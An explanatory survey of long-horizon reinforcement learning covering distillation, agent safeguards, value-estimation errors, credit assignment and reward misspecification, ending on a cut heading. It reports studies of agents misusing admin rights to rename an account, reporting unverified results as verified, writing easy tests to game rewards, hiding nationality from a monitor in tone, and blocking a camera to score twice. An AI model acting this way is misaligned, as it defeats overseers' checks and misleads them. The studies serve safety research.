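1. The student, the model in training, writes an answer to a prompt.
2. A teacher model reads this answer and, at every position, calculates its own probabilities for the next token.
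3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens written by the student, the loss is

(1/n) Σₜ D(teacher(· | x, y₍<t₎), student(· | x, y₍<t₎))

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Ordinary distillation can use the same loss, but the answers come from the teacher or a fixed dataset. If the student tends to write "17 + 8 = 26", it may never see that line in ordinary distillation. With on-policy distillation, it learns what the teacher would write next. This helps if the teacher would correct the sum, but not if the teacher would carry on from it.

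*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) includes a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The student and the teacher were both copies of FLAN-T5 Large, but only the teacher had trained on such problems. Before distillation, the teacher solved 20.5% of the problems and the student 14.4%. After distillation, the student did better than the teacher, and did best when trained on its own answers.

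This is encouraging but limited evidence for long tasks, because each problem has a short answer and nothing in the environment changes. The method also requires a teacher that can choose good actions in the situations the student reaches, and the teacher has to process everything the student writes. In its usual form, the loss doesn't credit a token for what happens later, so the method is a kind of myopic optimisation.

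### Which safeguards would have reached the error

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied safeguards by examining 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, mostly on questions that required several steps of research. For each run, they traced the earliest error that led to the failure and listed the safeguards that could have detected it and acted on the affected part of the system.

| Safeguard | Could have reached the error | Most direct safeguard |
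|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agents ignored | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Goal, limits and success criteria fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stopping or changing course when progress stalls | 40% | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Checkpoints | 1% | 0 |

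The independent judge ranks first because evidence of the error was often available before the run failed. Something contradicted the error in 68 of the 95 runs, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Recording sources was the most direct safeguard more often than any other measure, because about a quarter of the errors were fabrications and a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected most of them.

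These figures come from Claude, which read each failed run as the annotator and judged what would have helped. The researchers did not test the safeguards by rerunning agents, or measure how well these judgements agreed with those of human annotators. The 74% figure also rests on the assumption that a judge who sees the evidence will recognise what it means, and the low scores on TRAVERSE are a reason to doubt this. The table is more useful for choosing which safeguards to test than for estimating how many failures they would prevent.

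Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. These figures overstate how often repair fails, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out most runs in which an agent noticed a mistake and repaired it. One of the systems, Magentic-One, already had a rule that detected loops and prompted its agents to make a new plan. The new plan usually changed the next action but was based on the same false belief that had caused the loop, so the agents soon got stuck in a similar way.

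### Checkpoints and fresh starts

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state that it can return to later. It can't detect an error, which probably explains its low position in the table. In a test more favourable to checkpoints, Wang, Wen and colleagues also asked whether returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough, and found that it would have been in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. Going back helps most when the agent has something new for the second attempt, such as a corrected plan or a warning about what went wrong.

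A reset clears the agent's conversation but leaves its files and environment unchanged. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes coding agents that ran for tens of hours. When the conversation became too long, the software replaced it with a summary, but after a few hours the agents still became less active and often fell into idle loops. The researchers then restarted the session every hour. Five minutes before each restart, the agent received a message to update its notes, which it could read in the next session.

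They report that this helped but give no figures, and they expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents improve. The result fits the running-total experiment, in which a history full of mistakes made new ones more likely. A reset removes that history, but a false belief survives if the agent has written it in its notes. The agent can also lose details that it didn't record.

### Actions that can't be undone

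Restoring an agent from a checkpoint doesn't undo the changes it made to its environment. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent, which had administrator rights, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring a checkpoint could have ended the wait, but the account would have kept its new name.

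Returning to a checkpoint can cause new damage. An agent that goes back to before it made a payment may pay again, because its restored memory contains no record of the first payment. An agent may also repeat a request when the confirmation gets lost. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite two benchmarks from 2026 that measured duplicate actions. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated an action that was still in progress, or a request that arrived twice, in 56% to 74% of trials.

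One remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. In LIMBO, putting a key on every request that changed something reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The key must stay the same when the agent retries. If the software derives it from the wording of the request, a small change in wording produces a new key, and the service treats the retry as a new request.

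Other actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, have no such remedy, so the software may need to ask a person first. Knowing when to ask is difficult. Agents rarely acknowledged any risk before the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found, and a search for suspicious keywords would have missed 77% of those actions. Limits on permissions depend less on recognising danger. If the agent in the simulated company had needed approval to change any user account, it could not have renamed its own, whatever its reasons.

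Approval is only useful if the person giving it can tell what is wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They also cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's.

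## How can long-run value be misjudged from data?

People can correctly label a photograph by looking at it, but they can't determine the long-run value of a lane change that way. Developers have to estimate that value from other estimates, from a learned model of the environment or from the final scores of whole runs. As tasks get longer, the errors in all of these tend to grow, and checking a new policy against old recordings becomes less reliable.

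### Learning values from other values

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The system observes a reward r and the next state s′, then makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The *target*, r + γ·maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), takes the place of a classifier's label. Only r comes from the world. The rest is the system's current estimate of the best it can do from the next state. This kind of learning, in which later estimates serve as targets for earlier ones, is called *temporal-difference learning*. It can use any recorded step, whoever chose the action, and doesn't have to wait for the end of a run.

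Taking the maximum of estimated action values introduces an upward bias. Suppose the next state offers ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten is about 1.54 on average. With two actions the figure is 0.56, and with 100 it is 2.51. Double Q-learning, a standard remedy, reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to estimate its value.

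The bias then spreads backwards through the updates, because each target includes the discounted estimate for the next state. If every update adds 0.1 to the error inherited from that estimate, the error b in each estimate settles where b = 0.1 + γb, so b = 0.1/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the estimates end up 10 too high, and with γ = 0.999, 100 too high.

Errors in estimated value can change which action looks best only if they differ between actions, and the least reliable estimates usually belong to actions that are rare in the data. A system that is still acting in the world will try an overrated action, get less reward than expected and lower its estimate. In *offline* reinforcement learning, a system learns only from a fixed set of recordings, so it can't try the action and correct its estimate.

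Errors can also build up without the maximum. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) consider a fixed policy in a deterministic task without discounting. The *residual* at a step is the difference between the value estimate at that step and the sum of the reward and the next step's estimate. If the final value is known, the error in the estimate at any step is exactly the sum of the residuals from that step to the end.

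Training minimises the average squared residual, which can be small even when the residuals add up to a large error in estimated value. In a task of 1,000 steps with a residual of 0.1 at every step, the training loss is 0.01, but the value of the first state is wrong by 100. If the residuals are the same size but independently positive or negative with equal probability, they mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 3.2. The loss is the same in both cases, so a developer who sees only the loss can't tell them apart. By contrast, a classifier's average loss on fresh examples directly measures how well it classifies.

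### A billion recorded steps

More data might be expected to remove such errors. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with up to one billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times as many as usual in this field. They used four simulated robot tasks:

- moving eight cubes to target positions
- solving a light-switching puzzle with 20 buttons
- solving the same puzzle with 24 buttons
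- walking a humanoid figure through a giant maze

The recordings showed scripted robots moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or wandering through the maze. The researchers made everything except task length as easy as they could. For example, the learner received exact positions instead of camera images, and every kind of goal it had to reach appeared in the data.

None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all four methods failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew from one million steps to one billion. Using networks up to 35 times larger, training for five times as long and making seven other changes helped on some tasks but didn't fix the problem. The same methods generally improved with more data when the task had only two cubes or 16 buttons.

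To see whether value errors were responsible, Park, Frans and colleagues built a *combination lock*, a chain of up to 4,096 states with two actions each. The right action moves one state forward, and the wrong one returns to the start. They compared one-step targets with 64-step targets, which add up 64 recorded rewards before adding an estimate of later rewards. Both versions had similar training errors, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true values, and this gap grew with distance from the end of the chain. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer.

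They then shortened the horizon in the robot tasks in two ways. Multi-step targets reduce the number of estimates between a state and the end of the task. A *hierarchical policy* first chooses a nearby subgoal and then the actions to reach it, so neither choice has to cover the whole task. SHARSA, their own method, does both. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, later reported success rates for three of the tasks with 100 million recorded steps:

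| Method | Giant maze | Eight cubes | 20-button puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning (one-step targets) | 4% | 0% | 20% |
| SAC+BC with multi-step targets | 82% | 0% | 19% |
| SHARSA (multi-step targets and subgoals) | 43% | 19% | 91% |

The first two methods differ in more than their targets. Park, Frans and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing SAC+BC with and without multi-step targets, and found that the longer targets helped substantially on many tasks. Only SHARSA made real progress on all four tasks, but it didn't master them all even with a billion steps.

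Accumulated bias can't be the whole explanation, because behaviour cloning also failed and it doesn't estimate values. Adding subgoals improved behaviour cloning too, and on the task with eight cubes, no method succeeded without subgoals. Park, Frans and colleagues infer that long tasks cause a separate difficulty for the policy, since the right action depends on a distant goal in a complicated way.

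In the blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park gives his opinion that current Q-learning doesn't extend to problems that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions. He also suspects that accumulated bias is why practitioners almost never set γ above 0.999. A lower γ limits the bias but makes distant rewards count for less.

### When the recorded actions are bad

Multi-step targets have their own bias. A 64-step target includes the rewards that followed 64 recorded actions, so if some of those actions were poor, the target is too low for a policy that would have acted better. Xu and colleagues estimate the typical error at the start of a task of H steps as

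error² ≈ (H/n)·L + (1 − 1/n)²·H²·A²

where n is the number of steps in each target, L is the training loss and A is the average loss in value from a recorded action. The first term comes from accumulated residuals, which they treat as random, and shrinks as n grows. The second comes from bad actions in the data and grows with n.

When H = 1,000 and L = 0.01, the typical error with one-step targets is 3.2. Using 64-step targets reduces the error to about 1.1 if recorded actions lose an average of 0.001 each, but raises it to about 9.9 if they lose an average of 0.01 each.

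Xu and colleagues' own method extends a target through a recorded action only if that action's current estimated value is at least as high as those of several alternatives, sampled from a model trained to imitate the recorded behaviour. They tested it on a combination-lock task after replacing some of the recorded actions with wrong ones. The 64-step targets failed as soon as the data contained any wrong actions, whereas the selective method had the lowest error at every length.

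After further practice in the environment, the selective method averaged a 74% success rate on six groups of simulated robot tasks, compared with 49% for the best method with fixed-length targets. Trained on the recordings alone, it reached 40%. About 77% of its targets were only one step long, so the gain came from choosing which targets to extend. That choice depends on the same value estimates it is meant to improve, a limitation Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

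Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, reduce the number of links in another way. For tasks that involve reaching a goal quickly, they estimate the value of a long route by combining the values of its two halves. In the best case, a 1,000-step route then requires about ten rounds of combination instead of a chain of 1,000 updates. But the method has to choose a midpoint, and taking the maximum over all possible midpoints would select the one with the most overestimated value. They therefore consider only midpoints from the same recorded run and replace the maximum with a softer version.

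*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon by cutting runs into short segments can discard information that no algorithm can recover from those segments.

### Predicting with a learned model

A system can instead learn to predict what each action does and then try out policies inside the learned model. These *model-based* methods have a reputation for compounding errors, since a small mistake might seem bound to grow if each prediction becomes the input to the next. In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) examines whether this reputation is deserved.

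The *simulation lemma* limits how far a model can misjudge a policy π. If J(π) is the policy's expected return and the rewards are known, then

|J_real(π) − J_model(π)| ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) · E‖P_model − P_real‖₁

V_max is the largest possible return. The last term is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, averaged over the situations that arise when the policy runs in the real environment. If γ = 0.99 and this term is 0.001, the differences can change the predicted return by at most 10% of V_max.

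As a share of V_max, the error grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which Jiang notes is generally the best achievable rate. The corresponding bounds for popular model-free methods often grow with the square of the effective horizon. In theory, then, model-based methods compound errors no faster than the alternatives, and sometimes more slowly.

Jiang attributes their poor reputation to the fact that developers usually train models on a different kind of error. The lemma concerns probabilities, but a typical model predicts a single next state and is trained to minimise the distance between that state and the real one. In a video game, a predicted image without the ball may differ from the real image by only a few pixels, yet everything the model predicts afterwards will be wrong. Distance is a reasonable measure when similar states have similar values, as in many simple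 control problems.

Training a model to predict only rewards can also fail. In a version of Jiang's example, an agent's first move leads at random to room A or room C. Going left earns 1 in room A and 0 in room C, and going right earns the reverse. In a false model, every first move leads to a room B, where both actions earn 0.5.

Suppose the recorded agent acted at random. The true model cannot predict the room better than chance, so it predicts the wrong reward half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. The false model is always wrong by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. Training therefore selects the false model, however much data there is. An agent that goes left in A and right in C earns 1, but the false model predicts 0.5.

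Park, Park and colleagues found that a one-step model's prediction errors kept growing over a 100-step recording of the button puzzle. Models that predicted the result of up to 25 actions at once had much smaller errors, because they needed fewer predictions in a row. With chunks of ten actions, their method solved the 20-button puzzle 99% of the time and the eight-cube task 30% of the time, better than any method in the table above. Neither it nor any other model-based method they tried ever succeeded in the giant maze. They attribute this to the abrupt changes in motion when a foot hits the ground, which fits Jiang's point about similar states with different values.

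Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error*, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) trained models to be accurate several steps ahead instead of one, which improved long-range predictions on most of their datasets when the observations were noisy. They then used the models to train policies to swing up and balance a pole. Without noise, these policies were only slightly better than those trained with one-step models, and with noise they were no better. This shows that prediction accuracy is an unreliable guide to how useful a model is, though a test on a single task doesn't show that multi-step training is generally useless.

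### Which step earned the reward?

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly avoids long chains of estimates, because developers generate fresh runs with the current model and use the actual outcomes. They still have to work out how much each step contributed to the outcome, a problem called *credit assignment*.

A common approach is to have the model attempt the same task several times and compare each attempt's score with the average. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.375. Every step of a successful attempt then gets credit of +0.625 and every step of a failed one gets −0.375, before any rescaling. An agent that deletes the wrong file, restores it and then finishes the task gets the same positive credit for deleting the file as for restoring it.

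Such accidents average out over many runs, but this can take thousands of runs. If one decision raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, a developer needs about 50 runs with each choice to detect the difference at two standard errors. If it only raises the chance from 49% to 51%, which is more typical when hundreds of steps each contribute a little, the developer needs about 5,000. Chen and colleagues find that a single final reward gives a sparser and noisier signal per step as tasks get longer, and they call credit assignment and supervision of individual steps the field's central technical problem.

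According to *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), most methods that score each step separately do so by discounting later rewards back to that step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the first of 50 steps gets credit for only about 8% of a reward at the end, even if that step decided the outcome.

Another option is to compare what happened after different actions in the same situation. This is more specific but noisy, because the result also depends on everything the agent did later. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weights the comparison by roughly the share of the variation in returns that is due to the action itself. If the action accounts for a variance of 0.01 and later events for 0.24, the weight is 0.01/0.25, or 4%, and the step's credit comes almost entirely from the run's overall result. If later events account for only 0.01, the weight rises to 50%.

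AdaStep consistently improved on existing training methods when tested with three language models in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments. It needed no extra runs and little extra computation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that also mixes credit for the whole run with credit for single steps, but sets the mix according to how improbable the model's response was. The paper reports that this method had the highest average success of those compared on ALFWorld and WebShop, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

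In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarises its work during a long run and cites the turns it rates as critical. Training then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task and gives the cited turns extra weight. This outperformed the strongest existing methods on difficult search and research tasks. The comparison across attempts probably matters, since even leading models were poor at locating the first mistake in a failed run.

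These results are good evidence that agents learn more from a final reward when training distinguishes between steps, but weaker evidence that the methods identify the right steps, because all three measure task success. As with compounding errors, replaying runs with one step changed would test this more directly.

### Why reweighting old runs breaks down

Before using a new policy, developers would like to estimate its return from recordings of an old one. *Importance sampling* does this by giving more weight to the runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a run is a product over its steps:

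w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

If the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might, the weighted average return is correct on average, but the weights vary so widely that a single estimate may be far off.

Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two actions at every step and the new one chooses the first 66% of the time. The two factors are then 1.32 and 0.68. They average 1 under the old policy, but their average square, or *second moment*, is about 1.1. Over many steps the second moments multiply:

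| Steps in the run | Second moment of the weight | Fresh runs that a million old runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 909,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 386,000 |
| 50 | 117 | 8,500 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 73 |

The last column divides the number of runs by the second moment, a common rule of thumb. At 100 steps, a typical run has a weight of about 0.005, and a few runs with very large weights largely determine the estimate. The same difference between policies hardly matters for one-shot decisions, such as which ad to show.

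Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but introduces bias. Jiang points out that using a well-trained model of the environment can greatly reduce what the data must cover. The old policy must have tried the relevant actions in the relevant states often enough, but it need not have produced the same long sequences. The estimate then depends on the quality of the model.

### Recorded driving and simulated driving

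Developers of self-driving cars often use a simpler, *open-loop* test, in which the system plans a path through a recorded scene. The score is usually the distance between this path and the one the human driver took, and the plan never affects the system's later inputs. In a *closed-loop* test, the system controls a car in a simulator, and its actions affect the situations it faces next.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree. Open-loop tests score a policy on the situations the human driver encountered, rather than those the policy's own driving would lead to. They often penalise safe alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, and other road users don't react to the plan. Closed-loop results depend on details of the simulator and the car's controls.

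Scoring a system by its distance from the human's path can also reward the wrong skill. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, this measure favours systems that only extend the car's current motion. That prediction is nearly always close on a straight road, but it doesn't help when a pedestrian steps out.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results from NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test that also scores safety and progress, with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. Earlier research had found no reliable link between distance errors and closed-loop scores, but NAVSIM's overall score was much more closely related to them. Across the eight systems with complete results, its rank correlation with the Bench2Drive score was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

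Some systems still ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Very cautious ones ranked high in NAVSIM but lost points in Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time. NAVSIM's measure of progress had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.45 for its measure of collisions.

With only eight systems, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the low figure for collisions is very uncertain. The figure may also be low because most of the systems had similar collision scores, leaving little to rank. Bench2Drive penalises slow driving, so some of the disagreement comes from how much caution counts towards each score. Neither test involves a real car on a real road. The survey recommends reporting at least one test on real recordings and one in which the surroundings react to the system.

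## Why does optimising a long-run reward expose flaws in the reward?

A system that estimated long-run value perfectly would still behave badly if the reward were wrong. In most practical tasks, designers can't write down exactly what they want, so they train on a *proxy*, such as the number of tests a program passes or the score from a reward model. The *true reward* is what they want, and they usually can't measure it for every run. Training favours whichever policy gets the most proxy reward, even if that policy scores highest only because the proxy is wrong.

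### A reward model that is wrong once in a thousand runs

For example, a task with ten steps and two possible actions at each step has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible runs. The recorded runs come from an agent that chose its actions at random. In 1,023 of the possible runs, the true reward and the reward model's score are both 0.7. In the remaining run, the agent overwrites the file that holds its results, so the true reward is 0, but the reward model gives 1.

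On fresh recordings from the same agent, the reward model is off by about 0.001 on average. But a policy that maximises the model's score will always take the ten actions that lead to the model's mistake. The measured reward rises from 0.7 to 1 while the true reward falls from 0.7 to 0. In a 20-step version, the average error is about one in a million, and the policy with the highest score still earns a true reward of 0. A system that learns by trial and error would have more trouble finding the mistake in the longer task, unless smaller rewards along the way led towards it.

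A low enough average error would prevent this. If every possible run makes up at least a share p of the recordings, an average error of ε limits regret to ε/p. Here p is 1/1,024, so keeping regret below 0.05 requires an average error below 0.00005. No single error rate is safe for every set of recordings, because some run may be rarer than the error rate, and the model can then be completely wrong about it. Fluri and colleagues conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

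In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of training. They trained ten reward models on preference data, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the others as proxies. A proxy's accuracy was how often it agreed with the "true" model about which of two responses was better. The researchers compared this accuracy with how much a language model improved on the true reward when they optimised it for the proxy.

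The rank correlation was 0.75 when the system picked the highest-scoring of several responses, and 0.61 when reinforcement learning changed the language model. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. Testing each proxy on five responses per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly. Accuracy is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to the results, even when each run consists of a single response. Real reward models may be harder to judge because, unlike randomly reversed labels, their mistakes are often systematic.

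Random noise alone makes high proxy scores overstate the true reward, but it doesn't make selecting for the proxy harmful. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. The model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and a response that scores four points above average has a true reward about two points above average, so the true reward rises half as fast as the score. In some of Wen and colleagues' experiments, however, the true reward fell as they selected more strongly for the proxy, which noise of this kind can't explain.

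### How the true reward can rise and then fall

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of how this happens during training.

A policy's *occupancy measure* is the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The policy's expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The occupancy measures that policies can achieve form a solid with flat sides, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. A reward function is a direction in this space. The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they differ, and when it is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

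Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a side, it can only continue along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose a coding agent repairs bugs and writes tests. There are only four bugs, and the agent has time for up to ten trivial tests. The proxy reward gives one point for each bug repaired and one for each test. The true reward also gives one point for each bug repaired, but subtracts half a point for each trivial test because someone has to maintain it.

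| Stage of training | Bugs repaired | Trivial tests | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No bugs left | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| End | 4 | 10 | 14 | −1 |

The angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 72°. At first, the agent repairs more bugs and writes more tests. Once it has repaired every bug, it can raise the proxy only by writing more tests. If each trivial test were worth 0.2 points in the true reward, the angle would be 34° and the true reward would keep rising to the end.

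Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training. If designers know that the angle is at most θ, they should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy reward vector. In the example, the proxy vector (1, 1) has a length of 1.41. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 while both activities increase, and 1 afterwards. With θ = 72°, the threshold is about 1.34, so training stops when no bugs are left.

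If the gain per unit of distance never increases during training, this rule picks the policy on the training path with the best worst-case true reward. But the rule is cautious, so it can lose some true reward by stopping early. If the designers knew only that the angle was at most 72°, and trivial tests were really worth 0.2 points each, it would lose 1.2 of a possible 6 points. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer applies.

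Karwowski and colleagues ran their experiments in small artificial environments, including grids, a walk beside a cliff and randomly generated transitions. They drew random pairs of reward functions and mixed them to produce proxies at different angles from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised more strongly for the proxy. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment.

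A further test varied only the discount factor. The fitted average fall grew from about 0.3% of the attainable reward at γ = 0 to about 1% at γ = 1, but the correlation between the discount factor and the fall was only 0.07. The angle between the rewards mattered more, with a correlation of 0.29. Looking further ahead made the problem only slightly worse in these environments, but the rewards were random and the agents couldn't interfere with how their performance was measured.

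### Actions that prepare a later payoff

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls reward hacking multi-step when getting the high return requires a combination of at least two steps.

In one task, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that must pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the code depends mainly on how many of the tests it passes. If the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, the model could write ten correct tests in which the answer is always "yes", and then pass them all with a program that always answers "yes".

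Suppose the model's honest code would pass 60% of a careful set of tests. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tests, honest code | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Easy tests, trivial code | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Writing easy tests brings the model no extra reward at that step. Their advantage of 0.4 comes only at the next step, and training on the whole return credits the earlier step for it.

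### Training that looks only one step ahead

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes this credit from later steps. Without further help, that would also remove any reason to plan, so an overseer adds a second reward for actions that seem useful for the rest of the task. The two training targets for an action at step t are:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: E[rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …]
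- MONA: rₜ + approvalₜ

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what the agent does next. If this estimate equals the return an expert would get from the next state onward, MONA has essentially the same target as AggreVaTe, and perfect training produces a policy at least as good as the expert's.

An agent trained this way gains nothing from setting up a later reward, even if it could work out how, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

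Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first two, both methods received the same reward at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The test-writing experiment started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was told to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Ordinary training produced easy tests and a high measured reward, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced a lower measured reward and better code. Both agents tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

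In the second setting, the same language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made each decision from its own rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost no mentions of it. Changing only the nationality on an application made the agent's decisions much less accurate. The agent had encoded nationality in the tone of its rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally and raised more doubts about an English teacher with identical finances. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

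One experiment suggests that the monitor didn't teach the agent to hide what it was doing. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still used the hidden code. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it tried during training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block its view and then push in two boxes. If the intended route takes six steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 20, they earn 0.94 and 1.80 respectively. An agent that looked only one step ahead and had a good approval signal did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons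 blocked the camera. When the approval signal was noisy, the agent had to look somewhat further ahead to complete the task, but it could still do so without blocking the camera.

These experiments are good evidence about what causes the hacking, because the researchers changed how far into the future rewards counted during training and kept the rewards themselves the same. But they built each setting to contain a hack that would increase reward, so the results don't show how often such hacks arise elsewhere.

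The result was different in a fourth setting, where two agents bid in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win cheaply. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them this. The agents tried several ways to coordinate, including hiding information in their bids, but always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up, but the result still shows that training doesn't always find a profitable multi-step plan.

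### What short-sighted training gives up

In 2016, expert observers thought the Go program AlphaGo had blundered with Move 37 against Lee Sedol, but the move turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would have given it little approval, so MONA would probably not have learned it. Because Go has an exact reward, a surprising plan with a high return really is good. When the reward may be wrong, such a plan could be a discovery or could exploit an error in the reward.

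How much designers lose by using only plans the overseer understands depends on how often surprising plans are hacks. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 5. Surprising plans all appear to be worth 10, and they are unless they are hacks, which are actually worth −20. If one in six surprising plans is a hack, their average value is also 5, so familiar plans are better only if hacks are more common than that. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also lists reduced performance as a drawback and warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

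The approval must also not depend on what happens later. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on the decisions of a second model that didn't change during training. The hack came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the second model. A prediction market could fail similarly if traders noticed the hidden nationality, correctly predicted a high reward and led the overseer to approve the summary.

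It therefore matters whether a system can learn to give approval without learning to approve of hacks. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval with the difference between the predictions of two trained classifiers. One predicted whether a run would end as intended, and the other whether it would end in a hack. Heath also reports rates for agents that used a neural network, from data that the MONA researchers had released.

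| Training method in Camera Dropbox | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best pilot run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row provides little evidence about safety, because the pilot run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that usually fails the task may not have learned enough to hack. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training, so it is unclear whether learned approval would work with more.

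### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

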